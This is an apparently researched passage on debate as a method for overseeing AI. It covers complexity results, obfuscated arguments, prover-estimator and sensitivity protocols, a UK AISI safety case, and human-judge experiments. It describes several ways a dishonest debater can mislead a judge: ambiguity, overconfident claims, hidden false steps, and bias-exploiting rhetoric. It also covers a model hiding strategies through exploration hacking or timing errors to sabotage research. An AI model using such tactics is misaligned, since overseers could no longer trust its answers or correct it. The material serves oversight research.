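Counting prime numbers shows how the opponents narrow a dispute. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (about a million). Suppose Alice claims 82,026. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge checks Alice's addition at each step and tests whether that one number is prime, instead of testing a million.

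Researchers generally believe that each row of the table covers more questions than the row above, but nobody has proved that NP is larger than P. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a conjecture about algebraic circuits that theorists had long considered a warm-up for that problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

A single adviser can also do more than the table shows. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a judge who questions one adviser over many rounds, with some questions chosen at random, can settle every problem in PSPACE too. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that such methods need a task with a precise mathematical definition. They can fail when the answer depends on a person's opinion, which has no known formula. Competition between two debaters still works in that case,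 which is the main theoretical reason for adding an opponent.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 theory puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. To expose a false count of the primes below 2³⁰⁰, Bob might need far more computation than any real system could perform. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which both the judge and the honest debater have manageable workloads.

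This form of debate represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a theorist's term for a black box that answers any question in one step. Here the oracle returns a person's yes or no. The judge consults it by asking a person, while the debaters use what they learned in training to predict that person's answer, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

One of their motivating examples is a long legal contract written by an AI model. They note that small errors can be expensive, citing a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. But nobody can afford to have lawyers read a whole contract for every training example. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all her reasoning, including the human judgement she predicts at each step. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads only the material relevant to that step and asks a person about it if necessary.

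The debaters do much the same job as the forecasters who predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts. But in a debate, an opponent with a reason to find mistakes picks the prediction to check, whereas Van Nostrand picked her claims at random.

If the task takes T steps, an honest debater needs computation roughly proportional to T log T, which is not much more than doing the task. The number of human judgements stays fixed as T grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The result covers only reasoning that a person could have checked in full, given enough time.

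The limit applies to each debate separately, so 10,000 training debates that each end in a dispute over a human judgement would still need at least 10,000 judgements. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's decisions and having people decide only some of the debates. This saves more time, but the debaters could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. After training, no person takes part, and the user relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

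### When people would disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the published studies and leaves out one that she considers flawed, predicting that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks a group of raters whether they agree. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

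If a simulation involves many chance events, Alice could cheat by choosing outcomes that are each plausible but together very unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states the probability of an event, and each debater then gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, and the event happens if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, neither side can control the result.

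The number of human judgements now grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final conclusion. It still does not grow with the length of the task as such. Suppose a plan is acceptable only when all of 364 separate judgements come out "yes". Lowering the chance of each "yes" from 100% to 99% reduces the chance of approval from 100% to 2.6%. K must then be at least 97, so a dispute needs more than 9,000 times as many ratings as it would if K were 1.

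A fixed number of ratings can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute takes about 20 million ratings even when K is 1, because the judge has to measure the raters' level of agreement to within about a sixth of a percentage point. The honest side is then guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 65 repetitions of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work. A practical version could measure agreement less precisely, and about 400 ratings would be enough to measure it to within five percentage points.

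### Twenty-three bits from a million steps

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted everything the judge has to read, whether in the question itself or in what the debaters have written. They define a question's *debate query complexity* (DQC) as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that is always enough for the judge to decide correctly when the honest debater plays well.

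They describe the work of answering a question as a circuit, a network of simple components called gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. Alice says the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob says it is 1. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts this record or points to one gate. He can point to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if Alice has written 1 there.
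3. The judge reads the location Bob gave, Alice's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if the output is wrong for that kind of gate, or if he has pointed to the final gate and its output is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

For example, a circuit might have the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first gate is an AND of the first two inputs, the second is an OR of the last two, and the third is an AND of their results. All three gates should give 1. To claim that the final output is 0, Alice might write 1, 0 and 0 for the three gates. Her third gate looks correct, because 1 AND 0 is 0, but her second gate is wrong, because 1 OR 0 is 1. Bob points to the second gate and wins. Alice could have put the error at a different gate, but she couldn't have avoided one, because the final output is 1 if every gate is right. If she is telling the truth, Bob has no error to find.

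Naming one gate out of s takes log s bits, using logarithms to base 2. The judge also reads one output and two inputs, so

DQC ≤ log(size) + 3

For a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Squaring the number of gates to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, raises this to only 43. Alice's record still contains a bit for every gate, and an honest Bob has to find the false one.

If a record of 2²⁰ gates contains one error, a judge who checks 100 gates at random has only about a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. Bob's help is therefore much more useful than extra checking by the judge, provided he can find the error himself.

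Having one debater write out the work while the other points to a mistake is a form of *cross-examination*, which also lets the judge question separate copies of the same debater. A copy that doesn't know which step is in dispute can't adjust its answer to suit the argument. Similarly, the liar in the digit experiment did worse after committing to a digit.

The debaters could instead work down through the circuit one gate at a time, and the judge would read one bit per level and one bit of input. For a shallow circuit, this can require slightly less reading than pointing. But if a million gates form a single chain, the judge would have to read about a million bits.

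### Which questions need only a few bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out exactly which questions debate can settle this cheaply. If n is the length of the question in bits, their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The right side is the set of questions for which the judge needs to read at most some fixed multiple of log n bits. The left side is PSPACE with the suffix "/poly", which allows a reference sheet of moderate length that can depend on how long the question is but not on what it asks.

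The proof uses cross-examination a second time. The 2018 result shows that a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE by reading a debate of moderate length. In the new version, Alice also writes out the calculation this judge would do, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The new judge checks only the step Bob points to. The other direction holds because a judge who reads so few bits can be directed to only a moderate number of places, so the debaters can shorten the debate to match and the judge's rules fit on the reference sheet.

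The judge must read close to log n bits or more if the answer depends on every bit of the question. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places next, so a judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places across all possible debates, and these must include every bit of the question. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits. For a question of a million bits, the minimum without random choices is about 20, the figure Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to illustrate the practical benefit. The actual number depends on how much work the original judge had to do. The formula gives about 43 bits if that work took n² gates and about 63 if it took n³.

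The formula also connects debate with an old problem in complexity theory. Proving that some question in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits would show that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the highest proven minimum for a specific question of this kind was about 5n gates, so it called such a proof a potential breakthrough. Results from autumn 2026 have since raised that minimum. As *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) explains, a theorem in an OpenAI paper from November implies that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes more than any fixed multiple of n gates. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a minimum that grows like n(log n)^η, for some positive η that the proof does not specify.

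A bound of 8n gates would therefore no longer be remarkable. To improve on the new result, a proof about debate would have to show that the judge needs log n bits plus an amount that grows faster than η log log n. A question can require a large circuit and still have a debate that the judge can decide from few bits, so the November theorem does not show that debates need more bits.

### What the count leaves out

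Counting bits or questions doesn't measure how long a judge needs to understand them. A judge can check an AND gate at a glance, but a disputed contract clause may depend on definitions spread over 200 pages, and it is still one human judgement under the 2023 theory. If experts needed 45 minutes for each disputed step, 10,000 debates would take 7,500 hours.

Some steps may also use concepts the judge doesn't know. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long narrows to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters agree that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique if those claims are true. Irving and colleagues doubt that people will always be able to do this, and a debater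 might slip in a step that only looks logical.

Other conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the parts simply add up, as the prime counts do, but it may not work in general. For example, the five safety tests all relied on the same doubtful assumption. If Alice has to state that the tests fail independently, Bob can expose the problem by disputing that statement, but the judge must still be able to tell who is right.

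A judge's mistakes are much more dangerous when the debaters can predict them. If a judge gets 1% of steps wrong at random, a debate between capable opponents goes wrong about 1% of the time, however long the argument is, whereas in an amplification tree such errors build up with every step. But if a judge predictably gets one step in every thousand wrong, a million-step argument gives a liar about 1,000 places to hide an error. The liar's opponent can find the error and still lose. A dishonest opponent can also attack a correct argument by pointing to a correct step that the judge will wrongly reject.

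The 2023 theory allows for variation in people's answers but treats their overall pattern as the correct standard, so if 75% of raters see a flaw that isn't there, a debater who predicts 75% wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. Irving and colleagues were particularly worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. They suggested using several judges or choosing people who are less prone to this bias.

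All these results also require the honest debater to find the error. The 2026 theory assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power, and the 2023 theory assumes that the honest debater can redo the work and predict human judgements accurately. Training one model to play both sides keeps them about equally strong, but the liar may have the easier task. An *obfuscated argument* is a wrong argument spread over so many steps that neither side can locate the error. Bob may be sure that its conclusion is false but be unable to identify the step that is wrong.

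## Arguments whose errors nobody can find

Researchers discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments by having people debate in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the early experiments, which they ran at the AI company OpenAI in 2019.

### Physics debates between people

Each debate had two people who understood a physics problem and a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one by whatever means worked. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object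 displaces its own weight of water.)

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. These debates were unreliable even when the judges were smart and motivated, could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the problem. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or steer the discussion away from weak points. The researchers therefore had each debater make a few short claims that the other could object to. The next round dealt with only one disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

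Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does sink lower, if the opponent denied that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air together if the opponent denied that water spills. The researchers responded with cross-examination, which let a debater ask an earlier copy of the opponent what a term meant. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters had to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer was surprising.

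*Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, describes later rules, including one that dealt with exaggerated confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look more accurate than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored probabilities with a logarithmic rule instead of declaring a winner. Relative to the honest opponent, the exaggerator then gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating loses points on average.

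Even after all these changes, the rules let a dishonest debater's argument stand if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Barnes played both sides in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction the jets must be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and would push the water further. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

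Barnes and Christiano then built longer arguments of this kind, with many branching subclaims, and believed they could do so for every physics question they had been studying. The evidence is informal because they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

### One false step in a hundred

An obfuscated argument can have so few false steps that a random search is unlikely to find them. For example, Alice might claim that a certain 617-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The smaller factor is no larger than the number's square root. Alice divides the numbers up to that point into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no prime factor of the number. Exactly one of these claims is false. If she chooses the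 ranges so that the factor is equally likely to be in any of them, each claim looks 99% likely to be true to both debaters.

If Bob could reliably pick out the false claim, he could keep dividing that range until he found the factor. Factoring large numbers is still believed to be too hard for ordinary computers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that nobody knows a factoring algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number's length. Bob can either challenge a range at random, with a 1% chance of being right, or say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

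A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose a judge thinks that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, and checks 20 steps at random. A sound argument always passes, and a flawed one passes 80% of the time, so passing raises the judge's confidence only from 50% to 56%. To reach 95%, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps. A judge who accepts every argument that the opponent cannot fault will accept Alice's false one. Distrusting all long arguments would avoid this mistake, but the judge would then also reject correct proofs.

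Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge why this kind of error is so hard to find. He had no such explanation for the errors in their physics arguments. Sound arguments about the same questions were also long. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each before they were half spelled out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

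They also gave a general recipe. Alice picks a statement that has about a 50% chance of being true. She claims that it is true and that, if it is true, her answer is right. If her answer is wrong, exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. If she defends each claim in the same way, after seven rounds she has 128 claims, one of which is false, and each looks more than 99% likely to be true.

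A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. A physicist, for example, may sense from experience that an approach is needlessly messy without being able to prove it to a layperson. An AI model trained on millions of examples may make many sound judgements that are similarly hard to prove.

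Alice could instead write out every step in full, as in the doubly-efficient debate of 2023. A model trained to imitate a human checker could then check each one. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified so briefly.

### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

*Prover-estimator debate* relieves Bob of having to find the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a simplified account of it, and the 2026 version of the full paper sets out the procedure as follows:

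1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
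5. In the last round, a person judges the one claim that remains.

The rewards depend on whether Bob's estimates are consistent. Suppose he gave a claim a 60% chance, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 85%. If Alice said 60% was too low, she gains an amount proportional to the 25-point difference. She loses the same amount if she said it was too high, and gets nothing if she said it was about right. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's newer estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, larger on average when Bob thinks her answer is likely to be right.

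In the example of the 100 ranges, simplified to a single round, Bob says that Alice's conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one of her claims is wrong and that each has a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice can gain on average only if she can pick a range and predict whether 99% is too high or too low for it. If she always says that 99% is too low, she gains one point 99 times out of 100 and loses 99 points the other time, which averages to zero. To gain on average, she would have to know where the factor is.

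Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that, on average over many questions, Alice cannot profitably dispute. He does not need vastly more computing power than she has, as long as she uses only a few subclaims per round. Their upper limit on the computation he needs grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice would have to split a 100-step argument over several rounds. The proof also assumes that Bob can draw on everything Alice knows. Irving acknowledged in a reply to readers that a much stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against.

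### What the stability condition rules out

Bob can give the same estimates when all 100 steps are true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so an honest Alice gains very little by correcting him. The protocol therefore requires a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a limit fixed in advance. An argument in which all 100 steps must hold has a ρ of 100.

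Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4. To deny the conclusion, Bob would have to underestimate the supporting studies by an average of at least 25 points, so an honest Alice would have plenty to dispute. The possible rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so her gain when Bob or the human judge finally tells the truth outweighs her earlier losses.

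The guaranteed advantage can still be small. With ρ = 4 and subclaims nested five deep, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or about 0.02% of the most she could earn in the last round. She may do better against a real opponent, but the training signal might be very weak.

The definition of stability has already needed one correction. The version in the first preprint left an error in the main proof. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

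If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, she loses on average. The protocol therefore misses some correct answers to avoid rewarding false ones. Barnes admired the mathematics but told Brown-Cohen and Irving that the protocol did not solve her original examples. She said it had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty was accepting the sound ones. She also considered stability a strong requirement, since it excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct.

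Brown-Cohen and Irving answer that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They leave open how often such evidence can be found, and whether a judge could tell that it is independent. In the earlier example of five safety tests that share a doubtful assumption, an argument could look stable only because the judge hadn't noticed that the tests share it.

### The October 2026 protocol

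*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of questions. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, and Alice loses at once if that sensitivity exceeds the agreed limit ρ. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice must defend it in the same way. A person judges the last subclaim.

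Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If most of the papers do not support the claim, she has miscounted at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of the 66 at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, without knowing whether she has miscounted any paper.

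If the claims are nested d levels deep, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so 191 debates would catch a false answer at least 95% of the time. Each debate needs at most one human judgement, so they would take at most 191 in total. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take 99³, or about 970,000 judgements.

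The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, its guarantee applies to each question individually, while the older protocol's guarantee covers only an average over many questions. Second, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice plays, which makes training harder.

However, the guarantee assumes the human verdict is always right. If the person wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 191 debates about 85% of the time. The organiser would then have to tolerate some losses and run more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

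Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better in this setting. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers, together they need roughly ρᵈ human judgements to check the argument reliably. That count includes any judgements Bob predicts for himself. A better protocol would need another source of information about how people judge, or would have to exploit Alice's computational limits.

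### A safety case based on debate

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had already worked out in 2025 what else debate would need in order to make an AI system safe. Its alignment team sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the sketch, an AI company uses a model to do research on AI. One copy of the model works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper and is then reset. Another copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The company has trained the model through debate and continues to do so while using it. To show that the research copy is safe, the company must defend four claims:

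1. Training has brought the debaters close to a point where neither could do better by changing strategy.
2. At that point, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share does not grow during use, because the training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the model engages in *exploration hacking*, deliberately avoiding certain high-scoring strategies in training so that training does not reinforce them. The team did not know how to rule this out. The second claim needs a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments don't win, human judges whose mistakes are not systematic, and stable arguments. The team gave no evidence for stable arguments. The 2026 results help with obfuscated arguments but do not show that real research questions have stable arguments.

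The fourth claim depends on how much harm a few errors can do. The team assumed that the model might time its errors to do the most harm. If it takes 1,000 actions before a reset and 1% are wrong, about ten could be part of a plan to sabotage the research. The company would have to show that sabotage takes considerably more than ten bad actions, and that the model can't continue its plan after the reset. The argument fails where a single mistake could be disastrous. The team concluded that nobody could yet make a strong safety case in this way, although better techniques might change that.

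### Testing for the problem

The team also asked whether obfuscated arguments would appear in practice as the theory predicts. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, thought that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Most debate experiments had used the QuALITY reading test and arguments with few levels. When a debater can settle a dispute by quoting a short story, an opponent can't easily hide a false step in a long argument. Irving wanted more experiments with people, and datasets that test for obfuscated arguments.

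Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who examine each debate closely, and requiring them to be right almost every time. An experiment that only has to show a statistically significant improvement needs many debates, which pushes researchers towards short, cheap ones.

Recent tests have used harder questions but were designed for other purposes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles, chosen because they were difficult and had answers a computer could check. Each debate had only two rounds of speeches. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life.

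*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) comes closer, with 255 arguments and 856 pairs of critiques. It notes that obfuscated arguments may be an even bigger problem in philosophy than elsewhere. But its ratings show how good people thought an argument or critique was, not whether an equally capable opponent could have found a hidden error. No public dataset seems to measure that yet. A direct test could use one copy of a model to build long false arguments with Barnes and Christiano's recipe, then record how often a second copy finds the false step. It would also need to record how often the judge rejects sound arguments of the same length.

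## How well people judge debates between AI systems

An honest debater who finds the false step in an argument still has to convince the judge that it is false. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often this works by having people read a debate and then choose between a true answer and a false one. The judges have chosen correctly between about 50% and 84% of the time. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers gave the debaters an advantage over the judge.

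### Debating a story the judge cannot read

The early experiments used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test from the 2022 sandwiching experiment. In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used longer debates and let the judge ask questions. Two debaters read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. Each debater defended one answer in turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which software checked were genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

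The researchers wanted the strongest debaters they could get, so 12 of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. They compared debate with consultancy, giving the adviser the right answer to defend half the time. They also ran both formats with the language model GPT-4 in place of the human experts:

| Correct verdicts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% | 74% |
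| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human experts, debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), so an opponent had little deception to expose.

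Judges reached the wrong verdict in 24 of the 154 human debates. In 11 of these, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in the story. In six, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could reply to the other. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More skilled experts should therefore widen debate's lead over consultancy. But they would also lie more skilfully, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest strategy their debaters never found might defeat the judge.

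Some judges were much better than others. Each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time in human debates. Judges also tended to be overconfident. Verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters and again hid the text from the judge. Debate helped human judges substantially, and their verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This supported the hope that persuasive skill would help honest debaters more than dishonest ones.

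### What hiding the text contributes

Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient way to make the debaters better informed, but it can make debate look more useful than it is. In 91% of the debates and consultations that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%. A judge who knows nothing about the story can learn from almost any genuine quotation, so part of the improvement over guessing came from the debaters passing on facts rather than from exposing each other's errors. Someone overseeing a long proof or an unfamiliar program can often read every line and still not understand it, so quoting the lines back to them would add nothing.

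Verified quotations also settle disputes unusually clearly. If a debater falsely claims that a character never left the ship, the opponent can quote the sentence in which she leaves. When debaters disagree about whether one step of reasoning follows from another, neither has comparable evidence to show the judge.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of gap between debaters and judges, with AI models in place of human judges. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

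The hidden text does not explain why judges did better with debate than with consultancy, because judges in both formats lacked the story. Human consultants also quoted slightly more of it per round than the two debaters did together, and by the end they had revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in the debates. Even so, the average judge in a human consultancy would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. Judges in the debates made better use of less evidence, presumably because they could give some weight to a claim that the opponent had failed to refute.

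UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research questions, notes that later experiments such as this one also omitted cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano's remedy for ambiguous language.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who might already have opinions on the question, unlike judges of debates about a story they haven't read. The study used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, divided judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones, and found that debate helped more than consultancy. However, most people have heard a lot about both subjects, whereas an overseer of advanced AI may have only a vague and possibly mistaken impression of the question being debated.

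*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which María Victoria Carro and colleagues released in October 2026, was closer to that situation. It covered ten technologies and discoveries, including supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers then removed some responses at random where necessary to keep roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong.

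Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the supersonic example, the true statement said the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one said the government had paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Next, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. One debater cited Concorde and the 1973 ban on supersonic flights over US territory. The other answered that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist yet. After the debate, participants answered again.

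In one condition, the last question was about a different fact about the same technology, to test whether what people had learned carried over. In another, participants questioned a single AI consultant instead of reading a debate. Each participant took part in only one condition and judged only one topic.

| | Debate, same question | Debate, related question | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 89 | 80 |
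| Correct before | 41.3% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 53 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 57 | 73 |

The study had 507 participants, but its main result comes from the 92 in the first column. Nineteen of them changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. That improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% (53 of 92) is a modest score when there are only two options. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

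The starting figure was also unusually low, since every other group began at about 50%. Some of the rise may reflect people who guessed wrong and then guessed again. Two other groups provide a check, because they also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 324 people went from 48% correct to 59%, with 58 correcting a mistake and 25 abandoning a correct answer. These figures are more reliable than those for the 92 alone and are clearly better than chance, but about four in ten people still had the wrong answer after reading the debate.

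Among the 92 people, those who started with the wrong general belief improved from 20% correct to 44%, and those who started with the right one improved from 62% to 70%. This is encouraging given Irving and colleagues' worry about belief bias. But the researchers deliberately picked topics on which people would have weak opinions, and participants with the wrong general belief rated their confidence in their first specific answer at only 61 out of 100. Someone with a long-held conviction may be much harder to persuade.

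There is little evidence that the benefit carried over to related questions. Accuracy on these was 58.4% after the debate (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), which is not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues note that accuracy on the debated question was almost the same. But the confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 points in either direction, so the sample is too small to show whether accuracy was lower on the related questions.

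Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. Sixteen participants changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, while average confidence rose by 16 points, more than in either debate condition in the table. An organisation that chose its oversight method by the overseers' confidence would therefore have chosen consultancy over debate. However, final accuracy differed by only nine points between debate and consultancy, which could be chance with groups of this size.

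The material also has weaknesses. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using sources such as NASA, and no domain experts checked them. One general statement they treated as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, depends heavily on what counts as an organ. Someone they classified as mistaken on that topic might just have had a stricter definition.

Besides having no verified quotations, these judges had a harder job than the ones at New York University in other ways. They read at most 600 words, could not question the debaters and could not learn from earlier debates. The university's judges received the correct answer after every debate, and many were experienced debaters. Hidden text therefore explains only part of the gap between 84% and 59%, and better training for judges might close some of the rest.

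### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In another experiment from October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether a debater could gain votes through style. They had AI models debate four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had been most inclined to blame. Each side described the case, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story.

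In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a particular bias:

- *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives, so the debater rearranged where earlier facts appeared in its argument.
- *Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers, so the debater wrote more and included an extra supporting reason.
- *Fallacy oversight* is a failure to notice bad logic, so the debater used devices such as straw men and false dilemmas.
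- *Pro-jargon bias* is a tendency to trust technical language, so the debater wrote like a specialist.

The researchers applied each style sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the one accusing the innocent suspect. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used a style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). If judges would otherwise split evenly between the two suspects, about 59% would blame the one whose accuser used the style.

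The estimates for each style ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, and the data do not show whether one style works better than another. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret, because judges may be responding to the content of an additional reason rather than to the length of the speech.

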